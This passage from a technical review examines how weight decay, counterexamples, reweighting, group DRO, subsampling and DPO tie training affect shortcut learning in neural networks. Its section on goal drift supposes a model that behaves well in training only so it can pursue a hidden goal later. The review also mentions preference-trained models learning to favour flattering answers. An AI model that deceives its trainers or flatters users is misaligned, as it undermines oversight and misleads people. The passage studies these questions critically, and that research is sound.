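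*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* applies the same formula to shortcuts, with V₁ as the squared norm of a shortcut solution and V₂ as that of a "structured" solution, which uses the core features. The paper predicts three regimes:

- With weak decay, the network keeps the shortcut for the whole of training.
- With intermediate decay, it learns the shortcut first and drops it later.
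- With strong decay, it cannot fit the training data at all.

The proof assumes that the loss gradient is zero for as long as the network uses the shortcut, so that only decay and random noise move the weights. In practice, shrinking the weights raises the loss, and the resulting gradient opposes the decay. All the weights can also shrink together without changing which features the network uses. The formula therefore gives only the time decay needs to shrink a set of weights by a given factor, and the network may still rely on the tree after that time.

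A more basic problem is that the paper contradicts itself about which solution has the larger norm. The formula requires the shortcut to have the larger norm, which the paper justifies by arguing that a shortcut concentrates its signal in a few large weights, while structured features spread theirs over many small ones. But its explanation of why networks learn shortcuts first and its discussion of large language models both assume that the shortcut has the smaller norm. In that case, the logarithm is negative and the formula doesn't predict a delayed switch. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) likewise proves that, when decay steadily shrinks the norm during training, a delayed transition can occur only if the first solution has the larger norm.

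The paper also reports that shortcut solutions had up to 37 times the squared norm of structured ones. Its CelebA results include a ratio of 37, but that ratio compares networks trained with weight decay λ = 0.001 and λ = 1. Stronger decay produces smaller weights whichever features a network uses, so the ratio is not evidence that shortcuts need larger weights.

### Coloured borders on photographs

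The main experiment adds a coloured border to each CIFAR-10 photograph. Each of the ten classes has its own colour, which appears on 95% of that class's training images, while the rest get a random wrong colour. Accuracy on photographs without borders measures how well the network has learned the objects themselves. The first network was small, with six convolutional layers and no normalisation, and was trained with AdamW for 200 epochs.

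| λ | Squared weight norm during training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Grows to between 5,000 and 14,000, then falls by less than 1% | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | Peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The norm follows the three predicted patterns, but the accuracy does not. Accuracy was highest with weak decay, where the theory predicts that the network should keep the shortcut, although the caption of the paper's plot puts the peak at intermediate decay. The stated training settings imply that a weight receiving no gradient from the loss would shrink by only 2% over the run at λ = 0.001, and by 18% at λ = 0.01. Decay could hardly have removed the border feature from these networks, yet they classified photographs without borders at least as well as the others.

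The prediction that the delay would be proportional to 1/λ also failed, with a measured correlation of −0.43. The paper attributes this to the absence of clean norm separation, a condition in which the weight norm closely tracks whether the network is using the shortcut. The condition is reasonable, but it was introduced after the results were known. The paper also applies it inconsistently, since the summary table lists the border experiment as having clean separation while the text attributes the failed prediction to its absence.

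In a second experiment, λ stayed at 0.1 while the share of training images with the right border colour varied.

| Training images with the right border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing, so the last network had learned almost nothing useful about the objects. The paper treats the decline as support for its theory, under which a stronger shortcut has a larger norm and takes longer to drop. But we would expect a similar decline without weight decay, because a more reliable shortcut lowers the training loss more. Under the efficiency argument, a stronger shortcut should also have a smaller norm, because the network has no exceptions to memorise when every border has the right colour.

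### Larger networks and natural photographs

ResNet18 networks, which are much larger, gave results closer to the prediction. When 95% of the training images had the right border colour, the networks were most accurate on photographs without borders at intermediate weight decay.

| Network | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
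| ResNet18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |

This is the paper's best evidence that a suitable amount of decay can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but it does not show that the networks dropped the border late in training. Decay could equally have helped them learn the objects better from the start, for example by keeping the effective learning rate high in the network with batch normalisation. To tell which happened, one would have to measure reliance on the border throughout training and see whether it rises and then falls.

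A fall in weight norm does not reliably show that a network has dropped the shortcut. A ResNet18 with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image, had almost the same fall in squared norm as the one with batch normalisation (67% against 66%). Yet its accuracy without borders was only 50.5%, nearly 28 points lower. The paper concludes that a falling norm is necessary for dropping the shortcut but not sufficient. However, the small network did best when its norm barely fell, which casts doubt on whether a falling norm is necessary.

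On Waterbirds, the small network's worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% as λ went from 0.0001 to 1, so decay made no visible difference. The network was trained from scratch on fewer than 5,000 images and may never have learned to recognise the birds well. Pretrained networks in other studies reached 60% or more with ordinary training. The result does not support the theory, but it is also a poor test of whether decay can make a network drop a shortcut when it has an alternative.

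For CelebA, the paper departs from the usual task and trains the network to recognise smiling, with blond hair as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly with stronger weight decay, from 89.1% at λ = 0.001 to 88.0% at 0.1 and 87.0% at 1. Average accuracy was two to three points higher in each case, so there was little reliance on hair colour for weight decay to remove. The paper counts the steady decline as a successful prediction, although elsewhere it recommends intermediate decay as the best setting.

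A further prediction is that the last layer drops the shortcut first, because it maps the border's colour directly to a class. In the small network, the last layer's squared norm fell 45% from its peak and the first layer's fell 31%, which is consistent with this. On CelebA, however, stronger decay raised the ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's from 0.65 to 2.33. The paper counts both results as confirmation, but this ratio should fall if the last layer shrinks faster under decay.

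### A grammar shortcut that networks do drop

Language models trained on simple grammar tasks show a late drop more clearly. In one task, the model turns statements into questions, for example, changing "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" to "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The shortcut is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the right answer on every training example, but only the correct one works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

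Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on this task for 300,000 steps. When accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving, the models got fewer than 40% of the new kind right on average. By the end of training, they got nearly 90% right. Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers could not learn the rule, partly because they stopped training too soon.

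The weight norm does not explain the change, because it grew throughout training in all the models, including those that learned the correct rule. The shallowest models had the largest norms for their depth and never learned the rule. Models of intermediate depth succeeded most often. A better predictor of success was how closely a model's internal computation followed a tree structure, like that of nested clauses in a sentence.

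The dataset also included statements that the model only had to copy, and these strongly affected which rule it learned. *Sometimes I am a Tree* reports that when none of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 models kept the shortcut. When all of the statements had such a clause, most models learned the correct rule. To predict the next word of these sentences, a model has to track which verb belongs to which subject, and it can use the same information to form questions. The copying task therefore favored learning the core feature, even though the shortcut still fitted every question in the training set.

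### When the shortcut stops pulling

*When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes shortcut saturation as a different reason for a late drop. Once a network uses the shortcut to fit the majority examples, their gradients nearly vanish, so further learning comes mostly from the counterexamples.

Its small transformers were trained on the odd-or-even task described earlier, with five whole numbers between 0 and 19 and the parity of the largest as the shortcut. For each setting, 30 networks were trained with λ = 0.1 and different random seeds. A network counted as having generalised if, at any check during training, it correctly answered all 2,048 test examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

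| Training examples where the shortcut is right | Two layers, two attention heads | One layer, one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% generalised | 33% generalised |
| 70% | 43% generalised | 7% generalised |
| 90% | 77% generalised | 0% generalised |

In the two-layer networks that succeeded at 90%, accuracy on these test examples first fell towards zero as the networks learned the shortcut, then rose to 100% as they dropped it. The rise came after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes.

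In the two-layer networks, the average gradient from a counterexample at the end of training was about 17 times as large as that from a majority example. Some imbalance would appear in any network that has stopped learning, because the total gradient from the majority examples must then cancel the total from the counterexamples, apart from a small contribution from weight decay. With nine majority examples for every counterexample, the average counterexample gradient must be about nine times as large. The one-layer networks that kept relying on the shortcut had a ratio of 8.8, with the two gradients pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. Large gradients from counterexamples are therefore not enough to make a network drop the shortcut, although the paper treats the imbalance as the force that reorganises the network.

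In balanced data, the shortcut is right half the time and carries no information about the label, so the network has no shortcut to drop. The two-layer networks failed on this data because they never learned the true rule. A simpler explanation for the benefit of imbalance is that learning the shortcut trains the network to tell odd numbers from even ones, which it also needs for the sum. The attention heads that carried the shortcut already encoded this distinction. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks learned the rule even from balanced data, so imbalance seems to help mainly when the rule is hard to find.

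The advantage of a second layer is less general. In one variant, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder after dividing the largest number by 3. The best one-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 27% for the best two-layer setting.

All of these networks were trained with weight decay, so the experiment cannot show whether a network needs decay to drop the shortcut. Stronger decay can bring the shortcut back, since 15 of the 21 networks that found the rule at λ = 0.4 later returned to the shortcut. Some networks also returned to it at λ = 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the efficiency account, in which decay should keep a network using the rule once it has found it. Either the rule does not have the smaller norm in this task, or strong decay makes training too unstable for the network to keep using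 the rule.

Decay can also have the opposite effect late in training. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a small network generalised and then lost accuracy when training continued to about ten million steps. Adding weight decay of 0.01 made the drop in accuracy much smaller. The two results may differ because this decay is far weaker than 0.4.

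### Would a model's goals drift too?

Some discussions of AI safety extend the same reasoning from features to goals. A model might behave well during training only because this will let it pursue some other goal later. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour, so the training loss would be the same for all of them. Weight decay might then gradually replace the original goal with one that takes less weight to represent. It might even remove the hidden goal, leaving a model that aims to do what training rewards.

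The argument also applies to a well-behaved model, whose goal could drift towards a simpler approximation of what its developers wanted. The goal that takes the least weight need not be a good one. A large model already represents many concepts, so a goal built from any of them might need very little additional weight, and weight decay would then barely favor one over another.

The main evidence for goal drift is an analogy with the clean-up phase in modular addition, where researchers could identify both mechanisms and watch one replace the other as the weight norm fell. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much weight a goal takes up in a language model. The border and grammar experiments also show that the total weight norm poorly predicts which of two rules a network follows, even when both rules are known.

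## How do counterexamples remove a shortcut, and does weight decay help them?

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to train on counterexamples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Weight decay can weaken or strengthen their effect. A model too small to memorise the counterexamples learns less from them under decay. In a model large enough to memorise them, decay discourages memorisation, and combining strong decay with upweighting the counterexamples can remove a shortcut that neither would remove alone.

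### A dog in an open field

Suppose that every training photograph of a dog contains a tree, that no other photograph does, and that each feature is 1 when present and −1 when absent. Under weak weight decay, the model settles at w_dog = 0.5 and w_tree = 0.5. If we add a photograph of a dog in an open field, the model outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for it instead of 1. To reduce this error, gradient descent raises w_dog and lowers w_tree by the same amount. The sum of the weights doesn't change, so the outputs on all the other photographs don't either. Unless the model memorises the new photograph, the only weights that fit all the photographs are w_dog = 1 and w_tree = 0.

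A single counterexample eventually moves the linear model to these weights if there is no penalty, but the number of counterexamples matters when there is one. If counterexamples make up a share q of the photographs, the correlation between tree and label is ρ = 1 − 2q, and the earlier two-feature formula gives the following weights.

| Share of counterexamples | w_dog (λ = 0.01) | w_tree (λ = 0.01) | w_dog (λ = 0.1) | w_tree (λ = 0.1) |
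|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

With λ = 0.01, turning 1% of the photographs into counterexamples removes about two thirds of the tree's weight. With λ = 0.1, it removes less than a fifth. The output for a dog without a tree shows why:

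w_dog − w_tree = 2q/(2q + λ)

This is the same formula as for rare features, f/(f + λ), with 2q in place of f. The output reaches 0.9 when counterexamples make up a fraction 4.5λ of the data, which is 4.5% at λ = 0.01 and 45% at λ = 0.1.

### Memorising weakens a counterexample

A large model can also fit the dog in the field through details peculiar to that photograph, and keep using the tree everywhere else. We can calculate how this changes the influence of a counterexample. Let p be the example's weight in the loss (1/n in ordinary training) and r the error that the dog and tree features leave on it. Suppose that removing an amount a of this error by memorising adds a² to the squared weight norm. The model then chooses a to minimise

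p(r − a)² + λa²

The best choice is a = pr/(p + λ), which leaves a total cost of

pλ/(p + λ) · r²

Memorising the example therefore has the same effect on the model's other weights as reducing the example's weight in the loss from p to pλ/(p + λ). The example keeps nearly all its weight when λ is much larger than p, but its weight falls to about λ when λ is much smaller than p.

This is a problem for reweighting, a common remedy in which engineers give counterexamples more weight in the loss. In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, 50 are counterexamples, and the dog feature has a noise variance of 1. Suppose an engineer gives the 50 counterexamples the same total weight as the other 950 photographs, so each counts 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph. The results below assume squared error and noise at its average values.

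| λ | Relative weight of a counterexample after memorising | w_dog and w_tree with reweighting | w_dog and w_tree without reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.4 | 0.47 and 0.02 | 0.19 and 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.47 and 0.16 | 0.16 and 0.74 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 | 0.30 and 0.53 | 0.16 and 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 1.2 | 0.18 and 0.72 | 0.16 and 0.76 |

A strong penalty without reweighting barely reduces the weight on the tree, and reweighting with a weak penalty reduces it only slightly more. Combining reweighting with a strong penalty almost eliminates it. Decay made the counterexamples less effective in the small model, but here it prevents the model from memorising them.

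### Group DRO with a strong penalty

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks when they tested group DRO, an existing method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Their version gives each group a weight, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales the training steps by it. They trained ResNet-50 networks with the standard penalty of λ = 0.0001 and with a much stronger one, λ = 1 for Waterbirds and λ = 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

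| Dataset | Penalty | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong | 37.8% | 86.7% |

The strong penalty alone made the ordinary networks worse, especially on Waterbirds. They could no longer fit every training image, and their accuracy dropped first on the rare groups, because errors there raised the average loss least. Accuracy on the worst training group fell from 100% to 35.7% on Waterbirds and from 99.9% to 40.4% on CelebA. Average test accuracy on CelebA still rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, so choosing λ by average accuracy would have selected the network with the lower worst-group accuracy.

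Group DRO reduces the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, so a network can't do well in training by misclassifying a rare group. Under the strong penalty, it kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5% on Waterbirds and 93.4% on CelebA, and most of this accuracy carried over to new images. Under the standard penalty, both methods fitted every CelebA training image, so even the group with the highest loss had almost no loss left to reduce.

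A smaller group still loses more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. This directs more of the training towards small groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA.

Weight decay is not essential to these results, because stopping training early also prevents a network from memorising. Group DRO with early stopping reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty did not help, while early stopping raised group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%.

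### Why reweighting fades

Before these group DRO experiments, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether example weights matter in networks that can fit all their training data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and counted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this number had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different weights made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed (82% against 78%).

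They weighted classes rather than groups, but the explanation applies to both. Cross-entropy behaves like e^(−margin) once the margins are large, so multiplying an example's loss by 19 is then the same as lowering its margin by ln 19, or 2.9. That reduction matters a lot when typical margins are around 3, but hardly at all when they are around 300. An unpenalised network's margins keep growing during training, so the extra weight matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

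An L2 penalty stops the margins from growing without limit, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored some of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which does not penalise large network weights, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 penalty an unsatisfactory remedy because its strength determines how much the example weights count, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Calculations like the one above cannot determine the right strength either, because we do not know how much memorising examples would increase a real network's penalty.

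Reweighting can still work because many training runs end before its effect fades. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, while the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Batch normalisation also preserved some of the effect in ResNets, though Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping point for each method, reweighting did nearly as well as group DRO on images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, apparently because reweighting put too much emphasis on the rarest group.

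### Discarding most of the data

Engineers can also balance the groups by discarding examples, which is called subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed images until every group was as small as the smallest one. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, and more than 60% for large reweighted networks. The subsampled network's average error was 11.1%, compared with 11.3% for the small reweighted one.

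Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, but only subsampling changes which examples the model has to fit. In the earlier comparison, relying on the tree required a squared norm of 201, and relying on the noisy dog feature required about 501. If we keep the 50 counterexamples and only 50 of the other photographs, the squared norm for the tree is still 201, but the one for the dog falls to about 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51, so minimizing the norm no longer favors the tree.

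In the two-feature formula, subsampling makes ρ zero, so the tree gets no weight at any value of λ. Weight decay then doesn't weaken the effect of the counterexamples, and it isn't needed to prevent memorising. Larger models also did better than smaller ones on the worst group after subsampling, but worse with reweighting.

The disadvantage is the loss of data. In a set of 100 photographs, many irrelevant properties will match the labels by chance, and a network trained from scratch may not have enough pictures of dogs to learn what they look like. Retraining only the last layer on a balanced sample avoids some of this loss, because the earlier layers can learn from all the data. The odd-or-even task also showed that balanced data is not always best for learning the core feature.

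### How many counterexamples are enough?

A small share of counterexamples can be enough when a network has plenty of data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) also trained agents to play CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the study with the yellow line and the yellow gem. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

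They then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels made the agents go for the coin much more often, and larger shares helped more. The improvement is easy to misjudge, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the end still collected the coin in 59% of the randomised levels. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental hits by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

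The counterexamples do not need to cover every position where the coin might later appear. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere. Running to the end does not reliably collect the coins used in training, so the agent has to learn to look for them.

Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Cheese one step from the corner is a weak counterexample, because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese. How far each counterexample departs from the shortcut therefore matters as well as how many there are, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

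### Making counterexamples by editing

If a dataset lacks counterexamples, people can make them by changing the core feature and leaving the rest alone. In the dog example, an editor could erase the dog from a photograph and keep the tree. The tree and everything else in the background, including features that nobody had identified as shortcuts, then appear once with each label.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applies counterexamples to the task of deciding how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise. Editors revised one of the two sentences so that the correct label changed. In ordinary data, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label, and a model given only the hypothesis reached 69% accuracy. After retraining on data that included the edited pairs, such a model reached only 44%.

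The edits also improved models that saw both sentences. The table compares three training sets.

| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 pairs, most of them edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on the mixed set of 8,300 pairs gave better results on the edited test pairs than training on 60 times as many original pairs. On the original test pairs, it gave worse results than training on either of the other sets, partly because the shortcuts still work there. The first comparison somewhat favours training on edited pairs, since the edited test pairs came from the same editing process. Editors may have habits, such as negating a sentence with "not", which a model could learn as new shortcuts.

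Hand editing is also slow, and minimal edits produce little variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write variants that change a text's sentiment but follow its wording less closely than minimal edits do. In some settings, sentiment classifiers improved more from training on these variants than from training on hand-edited texts.

### Ties

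Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. If the better answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can learn to favour these properties. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified linear model that more data from the same source does not solve this. They propose tie training, which adds ties to the ordinary training data. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, with one marked as better at random.

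The method they study, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how much training has shifted the model towards the answer marked as better. Suppose the model favours the longer answer in a tie by a margin of 2. If the random label agrees, the loss is 0.13, and if it disagrees, the loss is 2.13. The average is 1.13, while a model with no preference would have a loss of only 0.69. For small margins, the average is approximately

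ln 2 + m²/8

The core features are the same in both answers, so m depends only on the weights of the spurious features. A tie acts like weight decay on those weights alone. In the dog example, penalizing w_tree but not w_dog would give w_dog = 1 and w_tree = 0, even if every dog in the training set had a tree beside it.

Moya and colleagues calculate how much ties shrink the spurious weights in the linear model. If ties make up a share t of the data, and the spurious features vary r times as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the weights shrink to at most

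(1 − t)/(1 − t + rt)

of their former size, assuming that all spurious directions vary equally. With r = 5, this is 64% for 10% ties and 32% for 30% ties.

In a test of the method on a small open language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Quality depended on properties such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant details, including the building's age and the size of the lobby, had a 0.99 correlation with quality in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs. In the runs that included ties, the ties made up 30% of the data.

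| Training data | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with no correlation | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Comparing the two kinds of ties shows that the benefit does not come merely from having more data. Oddly, the model in the last row did worse when the irrelevant details had no correlation than when their correlation was reversed. A model that still relied somewhat on those details should do worst in the reversed case, so something else may make the uncorrelated test harder.

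In a separate series of runs that varied the share of ties, the first 10% raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, and 50% raised it by 22.3. Ties also helped a small network trained on artificial data. Without ties, its accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, but with 25% ties it rose to about 70%. The network's weight decay was so weak that it would have shrunk an unsupported weight by no more than about 0.02% over the run, so the experiment does not compare ties with ordinary decay.

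Some ties affect the model more than others. A tie has no effect if the model already treats the two answers equally, because m is then zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore ran a model trained on ordinary pairs over a pool of ties and kept those with the largest margins in either direction. In a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under a reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the shortcut was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

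Finding answers that really are equally good is difficult. Small differences in quality do little harm if the spurious differences are much larger. But a judge swayed by flattery may rate a flattering bad answer and a plain good one as equal, and training on that pair would weaken a core feature. In both studies the researchers controlled the data and could construct ties directly, so the method still needs to be tested on ordinary human preferences. Balancing a spurious feature between better and worse answers is not a full substitute for ties because, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes, the feature can still gain weight through its correlation with the core features.

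### When nobody knows the shortcut

Group DRO, reweighting by group and subsampling all require someone to label the spurious feature. Ties and edited examples require less, because a varied set of them can break correlations that nobody has noticed. A model's mistakes can also be used to identify the counterexamples. Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) trains one model briefly, then gives the training examples it gets wrong more weight when training a second model. In the dog example, a first model that relies on the tree gets exactly the 50 counterexamples wrong.

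The first model must not memorise the counterexamples, so weight decay or early stopping can help here too. In the group DRO experiments on Waterbirds, the ordinary network with the standard penalty made no mistakes on its training images, which would leave the second model nothing to correct. It misclassified 64% of its worst training group with the strong penalty and 93% with early stopping. The strong penalty would therefore make the ordinary network better at detecting counterexamples, although it also made the network perform poorly on the worst group.

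The first model's mistakes also include examples with wrong labels. If 5% of the labels in the dog dataset are wrong, the second run will give extra weight to about 48 of the 950 majority photographs as well as to the counterexamples. Because the second run is a form of reweighting, its effect can fade if the network trains long enough to memorise all the training data. Engineers also have to decide when to stop the first model and how much weight to add, usually by checking worst-group accuracy on a smaller set with group labels. They therefore still need to know the shortcut, but they don't have to label it throughout the training data.

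If every dog in the training set has a tree, the first model can rely on the tree without making a mistake. Reweighting cannot help then, so someone has to find or make a photograph that shows a dog without a tree or a tree without a dog.
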